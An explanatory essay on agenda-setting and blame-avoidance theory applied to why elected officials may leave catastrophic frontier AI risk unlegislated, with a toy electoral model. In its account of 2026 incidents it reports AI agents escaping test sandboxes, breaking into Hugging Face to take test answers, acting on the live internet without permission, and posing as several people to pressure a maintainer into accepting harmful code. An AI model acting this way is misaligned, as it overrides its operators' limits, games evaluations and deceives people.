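# Why elected officials may keep frontier AI risk off the agenda

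## What it means to keep a risk off the agenda

A legislature can debate and vote on only a small share of the problems its members have heard of. Political scientists call the subjects it is actively considering its agenda. Often a subject stays off the agenda because nobody presses for it. In other cases people do press, but someone with influence over the agenda keeps their demand from reaching a formal decision, which political scientists call a non-decision. Elected officials may have self-interested reasons to keep the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) off the agenda in this way. If so, those reasons could help explain when oversight laws pass and why some never do.

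Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing computer code, summarising a contract and planning an experiment. Only a few large developers build frontier models. Newsday, explaining a White House order of June 2026, listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies sometimes called "frontier labs". In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, contains a warning that these models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks.

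Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that frontier AI models cause mass harm. People might misuse a model, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, or lose control of a model that carries out its task by means its operators neither intended nor noticed. The term excludes much of what legislators do under the heading of AI, such as rules on deepfakes, hiring software or children's use of chatbots, but this work is easy to confuse with action on catastrophic risk in the record. On 20 May 2026 a member of the House of Commons asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about warnings that advanced AI could pose existential risks on a par with nuclear or biological threats. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026), began with existing rules on AI at the point of use and new powers over illegal content from chatbots, rather than the risks he was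 asked about. A tally of parliamentary exchanges on AI would still include this one.

Salience is how important people consider a subject relative to other subjects, as distinct from their opinion of it. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 voters, 700 tell a pollster that AI worries them. When the pollster asks the voters which subject will decide their vote, 450 name prices, 300 name immigration or health care, and 20 name AI. A representative who ignores AI therefore risks about 20 votes, and fewer if some of those voters would never have voted for him. If 30 other votes depend on a local employer who dislikes AI regulation, staying silent is safer for him, even though most of his constituents are worried.

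Whether AI fits this pattern in real districts is an empirical question. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat in the US House of Representatives, told Politico that AI is "consistently one of the top issues" when he talks to voters at home (quoted in LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Foster was arguing for a new House committee on AI at the time, and voters who bring up AI may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills rather than frontier risk.

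### The incidents and warnings of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026), the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of hacking ability. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's answers. OpenAI had made the models less likely than usual to refuse requests for the test.

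Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The company traced the problem to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the UK government, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One Anthropic model, Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source software project, then posed online as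 several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model escaped its sandbox, and the investigators found no resulting harm.

The fullest official account of the summer's incidents came on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314). Narayan wrote that all the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that existing security practice together with comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He added that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions, and that if capabilities outpaced the means of control, the result could be a significant risk to public safety and national security. AISI was less reassuring about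 its own case, judging that the margin between failure and success had several times been narrow and had depended on human vigilance. Informed people could respond to these facts with alarm or with some calm, so a politician who stayed calm was not necessarily avoiding the issue.

The warnings from company staff began the next day. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are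 gambling with our lives* (2026). The progressive news site Common Dreams quoted Hubinger's estimate that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. It also quoted his colleague Samuel Marks as saying that developers carry on because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. Sceptics have long suspected that such talk serves to make the products look all-powerful, but Coxon denied that his was a "marketing stunt".

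Officials responded within the powers they already had. The European Union had the AI Act. On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, told journalists that the Commission could in extreme cases restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers disputed how far the Act reached, according to Constantin (2026, *AI must remain under human direction*).

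Britain had no equivalent statute. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to ask Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments still sufficed (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In his statement three days later, Narayan offered security guidance and £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, but announced no bill on frontier models. On 23 September he wrote to the chair of the business committee that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Asked about Coxon's warning a few days later, he said that the risks had grown and that countries must build their defences (Stan, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*, 2026).

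In the United States, Congress and the White House responded differently. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, promised a bill to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) and pause AI development. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill, and Senator Josh Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack. On 13 September, President Donald Trump conceded that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). An executive order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September, and the vice president praised them as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*,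 2026). Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

### Four explanations for silence

When a legislature has passed nothing on catastrophic AI risk, the position of any one member may fit one of four explanations. In strategic avoidance, she knows about the risk but keeps quiet because raising it would harm her interests, a motive close to the one in the political scientist R. Kent Weaver's work on blame. In inattention, she does not know about the risk or has no time for it. In sincere disagreement, she opposes action because she thinks the danger is small or the remedy is worse. In blocked action, she wants a law, but party leaders, the other chamber or the executive stop her, or the legislative session ends first. Each explanation should leave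 different evidence.

| Explanation | What the record should contain | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic avoidance | Signs of knowledge in private (briefings, letters, remarks to colleagues) beside silence in public; more silence where speaking costs more | Equal silence among members who would pay nothing for speaking |
| Inattention | No questions, meetings or staff work, in private or in public; quick interest once information arrives | Proof that the member had received detailed briefings long before |
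| Sincere disagreement | Open argument that the risk is small or the remedy harmful, with the same argument in private; votes against bills | A private view that contradicts the public one |
| Blocked action | Sponsors, published text and requests for hearings, but no floor vote; or passage and then a veto | Sponsors who control the calendar and leave it unused |

Outsiders rarely know what an official privately knows, so they struggle to tell whether she is avoiding a risk or has not paid attention to it. In September 2026 Sanders arranged a closed-door briefing for lawmakers of both parties with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two other experts. An attendance list would identify members who could no longer claim ignorance, but it would not explain why any of them then kept quiet, since a senator can leave unconvinced or simply go back to other work. It is more informative to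 compare how the same person acts when the political risk of speaking changes, such as before and after an election or the announcement of her retirement.

Sudden activity is no easier to interpret. LaCasse relates that people with knowledge of the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks told the news site Semafor that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Coxon was not the first insider to resign over safety, and the September resignation differed mainly in the size of its audience. Busy senators may have noticed the subject only when everyone around them was talking about it. They may equally have known about it for years and acted once silence became riskier than acting. Evidence of what they knew before the summer would show which explanation is right. Blocked action is a weak explanation for Cruz and Thune's earlier silence, because Thune leads the Senate majority and Cruz chairs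 the committee responsible for commerce and technology. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complained in the same week that Cruz's committee had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

Trump has kept up a public argument over time, which is the main mark of sincere disagreement. In May he cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the June order, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that by early October he had called existential risk from AI a "hoax". The June order fits that word less well, because it set up a process for companies to share models with the government voluntarily, and a president who saw no danger at all would have little need for one. Public argument is also an easy way to hide other motives. A politician who fears donors more than he doubts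 the science can say that regulation would help China, and observers could contradict him only with his private remarks, if those ever came out.

A bill that has sponsors but never gets a floor vote is usually a sign of blocked action, but a member can also introduce a bill she knows will fail in order to get credit for it. Signs of effort, such as attempts to attach the text to a must-pass bill, help distinguish the two cases. California had a clear case of blocking in 2024, when the governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill that the legislature had passed. Blocking by party leaders is harder to classify. A leader who keeps a bill off the floor spares colleagues a vote that opponents could later use against them, so one member's blocked action may be strategic avoidance by many others. The four explanations therefore apply first to individual politicians, and to a legislature only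 after someone has worked out who wanted what.

### Five dates

Five dates make the histories of different legislatures comparable.

1. The first official statement of the risk is the day on which a minister, legislator, committee or agency first describes catastrophic AI risk, on the record, as a public problem. Remarks about AI in general do not count.
2. The first bill text is the day on which a sponsor publishes actual wording. Announcements are a poor substitute: on 9 September Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce his superintelligence ban, while Common Dreams reported the same day that he and Representative Greg Casar had introduced it a week earlier.
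3. The first recorded vote is the first one that ties names to positions. Many legislatures pass measures by voice, which leaves voters nothing to hold a member to.
4. Enactment is the day on which the last necessary signature or vote turns a bill into law.
5. Entry into force is the day on which the law takes legal effect. Its duties may bind developers or agencies only later, and in that case both days matter.

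The time between an official statement about a risk, a written proposal, a vote and a law taking effect is useful evidence of why action is slow. A long wait between statement and proposal fits avoidance or disagreement better than ignorance, because officials had already named the danger. If a proposal exists but no vote follows, the first explanation to consider is that someone blocked it. A long delay between enactment and effect can let a politician take credit at the signing while the costs arrive after the next election, though regulators also need time to prepare. As of September 2026, for example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had just signed AB 1405, which gives a state agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a registry of AI auditors.

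Leaving gaps in the law also counts as keeping a risk off the agenda. In November 2026, more than three years after the 2023 Bletchley Park commitments that led to AISI, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous development among the things missing from British law.

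## Theories of agenda control and blame avoidance

A gap in the law can last for years without anyone openly defending it. Political scientists have explained such gaps partly by how legislatures come to focus on a few subjects, and partly by what politicians fear voters will blame them for.

### Which conflicts reach a decision

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957) that a modern society has billions of possible conflicts but the public can follow only a few, so intense conflicts push weaker ones aside. Someone who wants to keep a subject off the agenda can therefore do so without arguing against it, by starting a bigger fight about something else or ensuring that no public body has the power to settle the matter. Much of this happens without anyone planning it, because every organisation favours some conflicts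 and suppresses others, a tendency Schattschneider called "the mobilization of bias".

Schattschneider's *The Semisovereign People* (1960) examines the scope of a conflict, meaning how many people take part in it. The weaker side in a private dispute gains by drawing in bystanders, and the stronger side gains by keeping them out. A safety researcher who disagrees with his employer about a model will usually lose while the argument stays inside the company. Jacob Coxon took such an argument to the public in September 2026 and apparently moved senators to act.

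If Schattschneider was right, frontier AI developers should prefer settings with few participants, such as technical working groups and voluntary accords, while their critics should press for hearings and publicity. The accord that the White House and the industry announced that month fits this prediction. But OpenAI itself disclosed the July breakout, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon, which fits less well. A company that wanted above all to keep the dispute private would be unlikely to do either, though it might disclose an incident that an outside victim already knew about.

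In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used Schattschneider's idea to criticize scholars who measured power by recording who won contested decisions. Robert Dahl had done this in New Haven, Connecticut, and concluded that a citizens' commission was virtually powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission could just as well have been so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would dislike. Similarly, if AI developers have never defeated a safety bill in a legislature, they may have no influence there, or they may have so much that nobody dares to introduce one.

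A year later, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined non-decision-making more strictly in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. It occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, power relations or force, alone or together, prevent a grievance from growing into an issue that calls for a decision. Deciding to do nothing does not count. The California governor's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 was therefore a decision, but when a legislator drafts a bill, shows it to colleagues and quietly shelves it, that may be a non-decision. Bachrach and Baratz's own example came from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. Its school administrators had real grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote and that few of its leaders were professionals like themselves. They never raised their complaints, so the town never had to decide on them.

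Officials sometimes keep quiet about AI risk because of a threat. For a threat to work, Bachrach and Baratz wrote, the target must know what the other side expects, see the penalty as a real loss, care more about that loss than about what she gives up by complying, and believe that the other side will act. If the threat has to be carried out, it has failed to make the target comply, but carrying it out can make the next threat more credible. A campaign fund that helps to unseat one supporter of AI regulation may never need to spend money against the second. A member may also keep quiet because she sincerely disagrees with regulation and finds the developers' case reasonable on her own values. Bachrach and Baratz would have said that she was responding to authority, which they did not count as a form of power.

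### How subjects rise and fall

Public attention also rises and falls for reasons that politicians don't control. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described five stages that public interest in a domestic problem usually goes through. At first, the problem is bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that a solution is near. Next, people learn what the solution would cost and how many of them benefit from what causes the problem. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about the problem, and a newer one takes its place. In the last stage, the problem gets only occasional attention, although programmes that governments set up when interest was high tend to survive.

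Downs thought that problems that gain and then lose public attention have three traits: only a minority suffers from them, the arrangements behind them benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and they don't stay exciting for long. Frontier AI has the second trait, since many people use the models and a few companies profit from them. The first fits less well, because hardly anyone has yet suffered a catastrophe from AI and in the worst case everyone would. It is also unclear whether AI has the third. Talk of human extinction is exciting, but television has no nightly pictures of it, and Downs observed that interest in the causes of the American riots of the 1960s fell once the riots were no longer on television.

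On his account, the alarm of September 2026 should fade within months or a few years unless new incidents renew it, and any new institutions should appear close to the peak of concern. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the claim about institutions on US government organisations and found that their activity peaked during or immediately after the height of public concern. Public support can last after attention fades. Resources' *Environment an Enduring Concern*, which reviews a decade of opinion polls, reports that pollution largely disappeared from the answers when pollsters asked Americans to name the biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up. A politician who watches only the list of biggest problems could wrongly conclude that voters had stopped caring.

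John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why even a strong burst of attention may produce nothing. He distinguished three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often through a major event or public feedback on an existing programme, according to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026). In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. A law becomes possible when the three meet in what Kingdon called a policy window, but Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Attention shifts faster than proposals can be drafted, so a workable one usually has to exist beforehand.

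For frontier AI, this implies that an incident will lead to statutes mainly where someone has already drafted a bill. Elsewhere it will lead to measures an executive can take quickly, such as orders, guidance and spending, as in Britain's response in September 2026. Kingdon's account also allows for innocent failure, in which legislators wanted to act but had no bill ready when voters were paying attention. An observer who sees only that no law passed could easily mistake this for avoidance.

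In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found that policy on a subject tends to stay nearly still for years and then change a great deal in a short time. During the stable years, a small circle of officials, specialists and firms controls the subject, and the public has a favourable picture of it, or none. Opponents break this control by changing the picture and by taking the issue to a different institution, or "venue", to use their term. Each gain draws in more participants. Civilian nuclear power in the United States was one of their main examples. Its image changed from progress to danger, and its critics found allies in new congressional committees, the courts and the states.

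A similar pattern in AI would be years of little lawmaking followed by a cluster of measures in several venues, with critics who had failed in Congress taking their case to Sacramento or Brussels. Press coverage should turn negative before hearings multiply. If hearings came first, politicians would be leading opinion, and fear of the subject would explain little of their behavior.

### Credit, blame and eight ways to avoid it

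None of this yet explains why an individual legislator would prefer silence. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), David Mayhew assumed for the sake of analysis that members of Congress care only about re-election, and concluded that they would advertise their names, claim credit for benefits to their constituents and take positions that voters like. Twight (1991), in *From Claiming Credit to Avoiding Blame*, points out that taking positions helps members electorally even when they could not plausibly have delivered anything, because voters reward the view itself.

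Catastrophic AI risk is a poor subject for claiming credit, because a member who helps prevent a disaster has no visible result to point to. It looks like a good subject for taking positions, because a speech takes little effort and few voters would oppose preventing a catastrophe. Under Mayhew's assumptions, members would therefore give plenty of speeches and introduce plenty of bills without trying hard to pass them, so some further reason is needed to explain silence.

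Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that voters are more sensitive to real or potential losses than to gains, a tendency he called negativity bias, so politicians work harder to escape blame for unpopular acts than to win credit for popular ones. The risk of blame is greatest when a policy brings large gains to some of a politician's constituents and large losses to others, since any choice will anger somebody. Weaver listed eight strategies for avoiding blame, and most of them have a possible counterpart in the politics of frontier AI.

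The simplest blame-avoidance strategy is agenda limitation, or keeping a subject from coming up so that nobody has to choose. A committee chair who schedules no hearings does this whatever his motive. A critic complained that Senator Ted Cruz had scheduled none. When a subject comes up anyway, a politician can redefine the issue by answering a safer question. Kanishka Narayan did this in the Commons, deliberately or not, when he replied about chatbots. President Trump's argument about China also changes the subject from safety to rivalry, although he may well believe it.

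Weaver's third strategy is to throw good money after bad, spending more on a failing policy to delay the consequences. Britain's September funding for AI programmes resembles this only loosely, since it paid for new work. A closer match would be repeated grants to a voluntary testing scheme after the developers had stopped cooperating with it.

Politicians can also pass the buck by handing a painful choice to someone else. *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (Weaver, 2013) calls temporary commissions a common way to do this and finds that they fail far more often than they succeed. They work best where the parties differ little on substance but need protection from blame for an unpopular step, as with the closing of American military bases. Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" may be buck-passing or a sensible division of labour, and its powers and budget will be better evidence than the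 announcement. Another strategy is to blame a scapegoat, such as a predecessor, an official or an outsider. Trump's complaint about "negative forces" behind the September warnings comes close to this. Blaming a company is harder to classify as scapegoating, because the developers did run the tests that went wrong.

A politician can jump on the bandwagon, dropping an unpopular position before voters punish her for it. Trump's concession in September that some regulation was necessary fits this pattern. Politicians of both parties can also circle the wagons, moving together so that none of them can be singled out for blame. The Senate's bipartisan talks would have that effect, though ordinary compromise looks the same from outside. Weaver warned that such deals hold only if leaders can win their own members' support, and each side tends to feel its concessions more than its gains.

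Weaver called his last blame-avoidance strategy "stop me before I kill again". A politician who expects to give in to pressure supports a rule that takes the choice out of her hands, such as a formula that adjusts pensions automatically. For AI, a statute could halt the release of any model that passes a specified test of hacking ability, so that no minister has to rule against a large employer. Legislators would still have to agree on the test, and they could later suspend or weaken the rule, as Swedish and German politicians did when they softened automatic pension cuts before elections.

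Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) distinguishes three kinds of blame-avoidance strategy. Presentational strategies deal with what officials say about an event, agency strategies with who is formally responsible for it, and policy strategies with what the government undertakes. One policy strategy is abstinence, which means not offering a service so that the government cannot be blamed for failing at it. Abstinence may matter a good deal for frontier AI, because a minister who sets up a licensing office becomes answerable for every model the office approves. If one of those models causes harm in a country without licences, people will first ask what the developer did.

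*Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance* (Hinterleitner and Sager, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of conduct by their timing. In the anticipatory kind, before an event attracts blame, an officeholder tries to make blame less likely and arranges for others to share the responsibility. In the reactive kind, once blame has arisen, she tries to raise the chance that the affair ends without consequences for her. The paper compares the first to Machiavelli's fox, which recognises traps, and the second to his lion, which frightens wolves. Strategic avoidance of AI risk would be anticipatory, but most of the evidence from September 2026 concerns reactive conduct.

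According to Hinterleitner and Sager, the fox gives up the credit if things go well, and needs both information about the danger and the formal authority to shift responsibility or alter the policy. An official who had no briefing on frontier AI therefore cannot have avoided the subject as the fox does. *Blame Games in the Political Sphere*, a book chapter on policy controversies, adds that controversies usually take incumbents by surprise, even though incumbents have much to lose from them. If so, a minister's lack of preparation is weak evidence of a plan to stay unprepared.

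### Who pays and who benefits

James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that the kind of politics a proposal produces depends on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: organised sides fight each other | Client politics: a small group gains quietly |
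| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organised minority | Majoritarian politics: broad opinion and party belief decide |

A frontier safety law seems to belong in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell, since everyone would benefit a little from a lower chance of catastrophe while a handful of developers would bear the costs of testing, reporting and delay. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the small group usually wins. Its members can each gain enough to justify contributing to a shared effort, while members of a large group do better to let others do the work, so many do nothing. Wilson thought such laws pass when a skilled advocate uses a scandal or crisis to rouse the public, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. In 2026, Coxon's resignation and the summer's incidents gave advocates such material.

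Wilson's table suits particular AI bills better than the subject as a whole. A duty to publish a safety plan takes some staff time at a few companies, but a pause on AI development would also affect the models' users, the firms that build on them and people with savings in technology shares. A law that broad would come closer to majoritarian politics, or to a fight between industries. Opponents have good reason to describe even a narrow bill as broad, and they use the argument about China to present a cost to developers as a cost to the nation. Developers may also disagree among themselves, because a rich company can absorb compliance costs that would burden a smaller rival. If the rich company helped write the rules for that purpose, the result would be client politics presented as safety regulation.

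A bill can also move between categories as information spreads. Twight, who worked on American asbestos policy, expected legislators to help an industry openly while its harms are obscure, then more discreetly once specialists know of the harm but the public does not. When the public can no longer be kept uninformed, advocates gain an audience and legislators start avoiding blame. Her second phase, concealed credit claiming, is the closest these theories come to describing strategic avoidance. Its signs should be informed insiders, public promotion of the industry and measures whose costs voters find hard to see. Frontier AI differs from asbestos in that company leaders and staff have spoken publicly of extreme danger, so politicians have had less to conceal.

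Even an informed voter may not know whom to punish. R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) gives three conditions for tracing an outcome to a member of Congress. Voters must notice the effect, be able to identify a government action as its cause, and be able to see the member's part in that action. When Congress fails to legislate, the second condition is not met because there is no action to identify, and without a recorded vote the third is not met either.

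Arnold argued that legislators try to guess what inattentive voters would think if a challenger or a disaster drew their attention to an issue, and weigh those potential preferences alongside the wishes of people already watching. A vote against a safety bill can do a legislator no political harm for years, then become the main subject of an opponent's advertisement after an accident. This gives cautious legislators a reason to prefer that the bill never reach a vote rather than risk voting on the wrong side.

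Some neglect may not involve self-interest. Jonathan Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) deals with catastrophes too rare for any society to learn from repeated experience. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and for an unprecedented event none does. They also grow numb as the number of possible victims rises, feeling less for a million strangers than for one named person. The law is a weak deterrent too, because a large enough disaster may bankrupt the responsible company or stop the courts from functioning. Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern for dangers people have experienced.

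*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports interviews, held between late 2019 and 2020, with 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the UK, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission. Several described governance as reactive and thought better systems would follow only after a disaster of some size. The sample is small, the researchers recruited it through personal contacts, and most of the interviewees were not elected, so it provides little evidence of how politicians weigh votes. Still, the interviews show that people close to the subject could expect inaction without suspecting anyone of suppressing the issue.

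### The problem of proving a non-decision

Many of these theories are hard to disprove. If a legislature's silence on an issue is evidence that someone suppressed it, and debate shows only that the suppression failed, no record could count against the claim of suppression. Bachrach and Baratz's *Two Faces of Power* adds to the difficulty by arguing that the most successful manoeuvres cannot be connected with any particular decision, and that those who dominate may not be aware of it.

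In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a non-decision is invisible, but argued that an observer can see the grievance beneath it and the rules and habits that suppress that grievance. For frontier AI, the grievance is visible in letters from committee chairs, resignations and unadopted bills, which show that people were pressing for action. It is harder to show that rules and habits suppressed this issue in particular, since committee rules and crowded calendars obstruct nearly every subject. Bachrach and Baratz also answered the charge that their method required mind-reading by arguing that courts routinely infer intent from conduct. But scholars can't compel witnesses and documents as courts can, and usually have to wait for a memoir or a leak.

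Geoffrey Debnam made a second criticism in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), arguing that the concept does not distinguish covert control by particular people from the general bias of a system. The two need different evidence, and only covert control supports a claim about a politician's self-interest. If a senator receives a detailed warning and then privately asks colleagues to drop the matter, that is covert control. If AI safety falls between committees on commerce, defence and science, so that none is responsible for it, the system is biased against the subject even if nobody is at fault.

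Comparing places is a better way to study why an issue stays off the agenda than looking more closely at one place. Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compares two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949. Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962, although the company had done little openly to resist a law. The towns may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not settle the cause. But it lets a researcher treat the absence of a law in Gary as something to explain, because a similar town with a similar problem had one.

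Weaver's eight strategies for avoiding blame cover silence, speech, spending, delegation and compromise, which is most of what a politician can do about any issue. Calling an act blame avoidance after the fact therefore explains little. Theories of agenda control and blame avoidance are useful only if they predict who will be quiet, when, and compared with whom.

### Predictions that could turn out false

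1. Among legislators who have had similar briefings on catastrophic AI risk, those with more to lose by speaking, such as members in close races or with large AI employers in their districts, will speak about it less. If safe and exposed members are equally quiet, inattention or disagreement is the better explanation.
2. Members will say more about the risk after announcing their retirement than before, by comparison with colleagues who are standing again. No change would count against strategic avoidance.
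3. Hearings and bills on catastrophic risk will jump after visible incidents and then fall back, though not to their old level. A steady rise that ignores incidents would contradict Downs and also Baumgartner and Jones.
4. Legislatures that had a published frontier bill before an incident will enact a law sooner than those that had none. If they do not, Kingdon's emphasis on ready proposals is misplaced here.
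5. The first laws to pass will put modest duties on a few large developers, and general pauses or bans will fail. Wilson's table would be a poor guide if a broad ban passed first.
6. Frontier bills will usually die without a recorded vote or pass by wide margins. Frequent close votes would show that members do not fear leaving a record.
7. Voters will blame a politician more for harm that follows a law or licence she approved than for the same harm after she did nothing. If they blame inaction just as much, silence offers her little protection, and the self-interested case for it largely collapses.

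## A model of when a legislator acts, waits or avoids the subject

Whether silence protects a legislator depends on how the blame she risks compares with what she would lose by acting. In a simple model of this comparison, one legislator cares only about her vote share at the next election and must decide whether to back a frontier AI safety law.

If she backs the law, she loses some support because donors, employers or party colleagues oppose it. In the United States, a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections, might also run advertisements against her. But she gains some credit with voters who like the law. If a disaster becomes visible before the election, voters divide the blame among politicians, officials and companies, and her share depends on her record.

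| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| c | Electoral cost of backing the law | 3 points |
| b | Credit for backing it | 0.5 points |
| p | Chance that a disaster becomes visible before the election | varies |
| L | Total blame after a disaster | 20 points |
| k | Her share if someone publicly warned her and she did nothing | 0.5 |
| u | Her share if nobody ever warned her | 0.1 |
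| s | Her share if she had backed the law | 0.1 |

The values are illustrative, not estimates, and are in points of vote share. A warning counts only if it is public, such as a scientist's testimony at a hearing the legislator attends, because an opponent can quote it later. A private briefing doesn't count unless it leaks.

If she backs the law, she expects her vote share to change by b − c − psL. If she does nothing after a warning, she expects to lose pkL. Backing the law is the better choice when

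b + p(k − s)L > c

With the values above, this becomes 0.5 + 8p > 3, so she acts only if p is above 31.25%. For a legislator whom nobody has warned, u replaces k. Since u and s are equal here, acting does not reduce her blame, and she would back the law only if b exceeded c. Because b is less than c, she does nothing, however likely the disaster is.

| Chance of a visible disaster | Loss if never warned and idle | Loss if warned and idle | Loss if warned and backs the law | Value of avoiding the warning |
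|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

When p is 30%, a hearing that puts a warning on the record loses her 2.4 points, so she has good reason to ask the committee chair not to hold it. The loss grows with p until it reaches 2.5 points at the threshold for action, then stays level because a warned legislator limits her losses by backing the law. If voters blamed an unwarned legislator somewhat more than one who had acted, the loss from a hearing would peak at the threshold and then shrink.

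If the legislator's estimate of the danger is below the threshold, avoiding the warning changes only how much blame she takes, since she would have done nothing anyway. Above the threshold, the law also loses a supporter when a hearing is cancelled. A legislator who sincerely puts the chance at 1% would gain only 0.08 points by avoiding a hearing, so a legislator's efforts to avoid the subject suggest that she takes the danger fairly seriously.

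All this assumes that voters forgive ignorance. *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013) offers some support from a laboratory game in which one player divided money and could choose not to learn how the division affected another player. When the result was unfair, third parties gave lighter punishments to players who had chosen not to know than to those who had known. Voters may be less forgiving if a reporter finds out that a chair cancelled a hearing to avoid the evidence. If u rose to 0.5, avoiding the warning would bring no benefit, and unwarned legislators would act at the same 31.25% as warned ones. Legislators may also stay ignorant for reasons other than avoiding blame. *Clueless Politicians* (Cotton and Li, 2016) connects their ignorance with lobbying.

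### What moves the threshold

Small changes in credit (b) or cost (c) move the threshold a lot. Raising b from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers it from 31.25% to 6.25%, and so does cutting c from 3 to 1.

How well the law works matters much less to her. The calculation so far assumes that the law leaves p unchanged, but even a law that removed the danger completely would lower the threshold only to 25%, because backing the law already protects her from most of the blame, whether or not it works. She therefore has little electoral reason to prefer a strong law to a weak one that looks the same to voters.

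Her incentive also does not keep pace with the size of the disaster. A larger disaster brings more blame, but she can lose her seat only once, so beyond some point further deaths add nothing to L. A catastrophe that ended elections would bring no electoral blame. Fear of voters therefore gives her a reason to prevent disasters that the political system would survive, but little reason to prevent the worst ones that AI researchers warn about.

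### Timing and cheap substitutes

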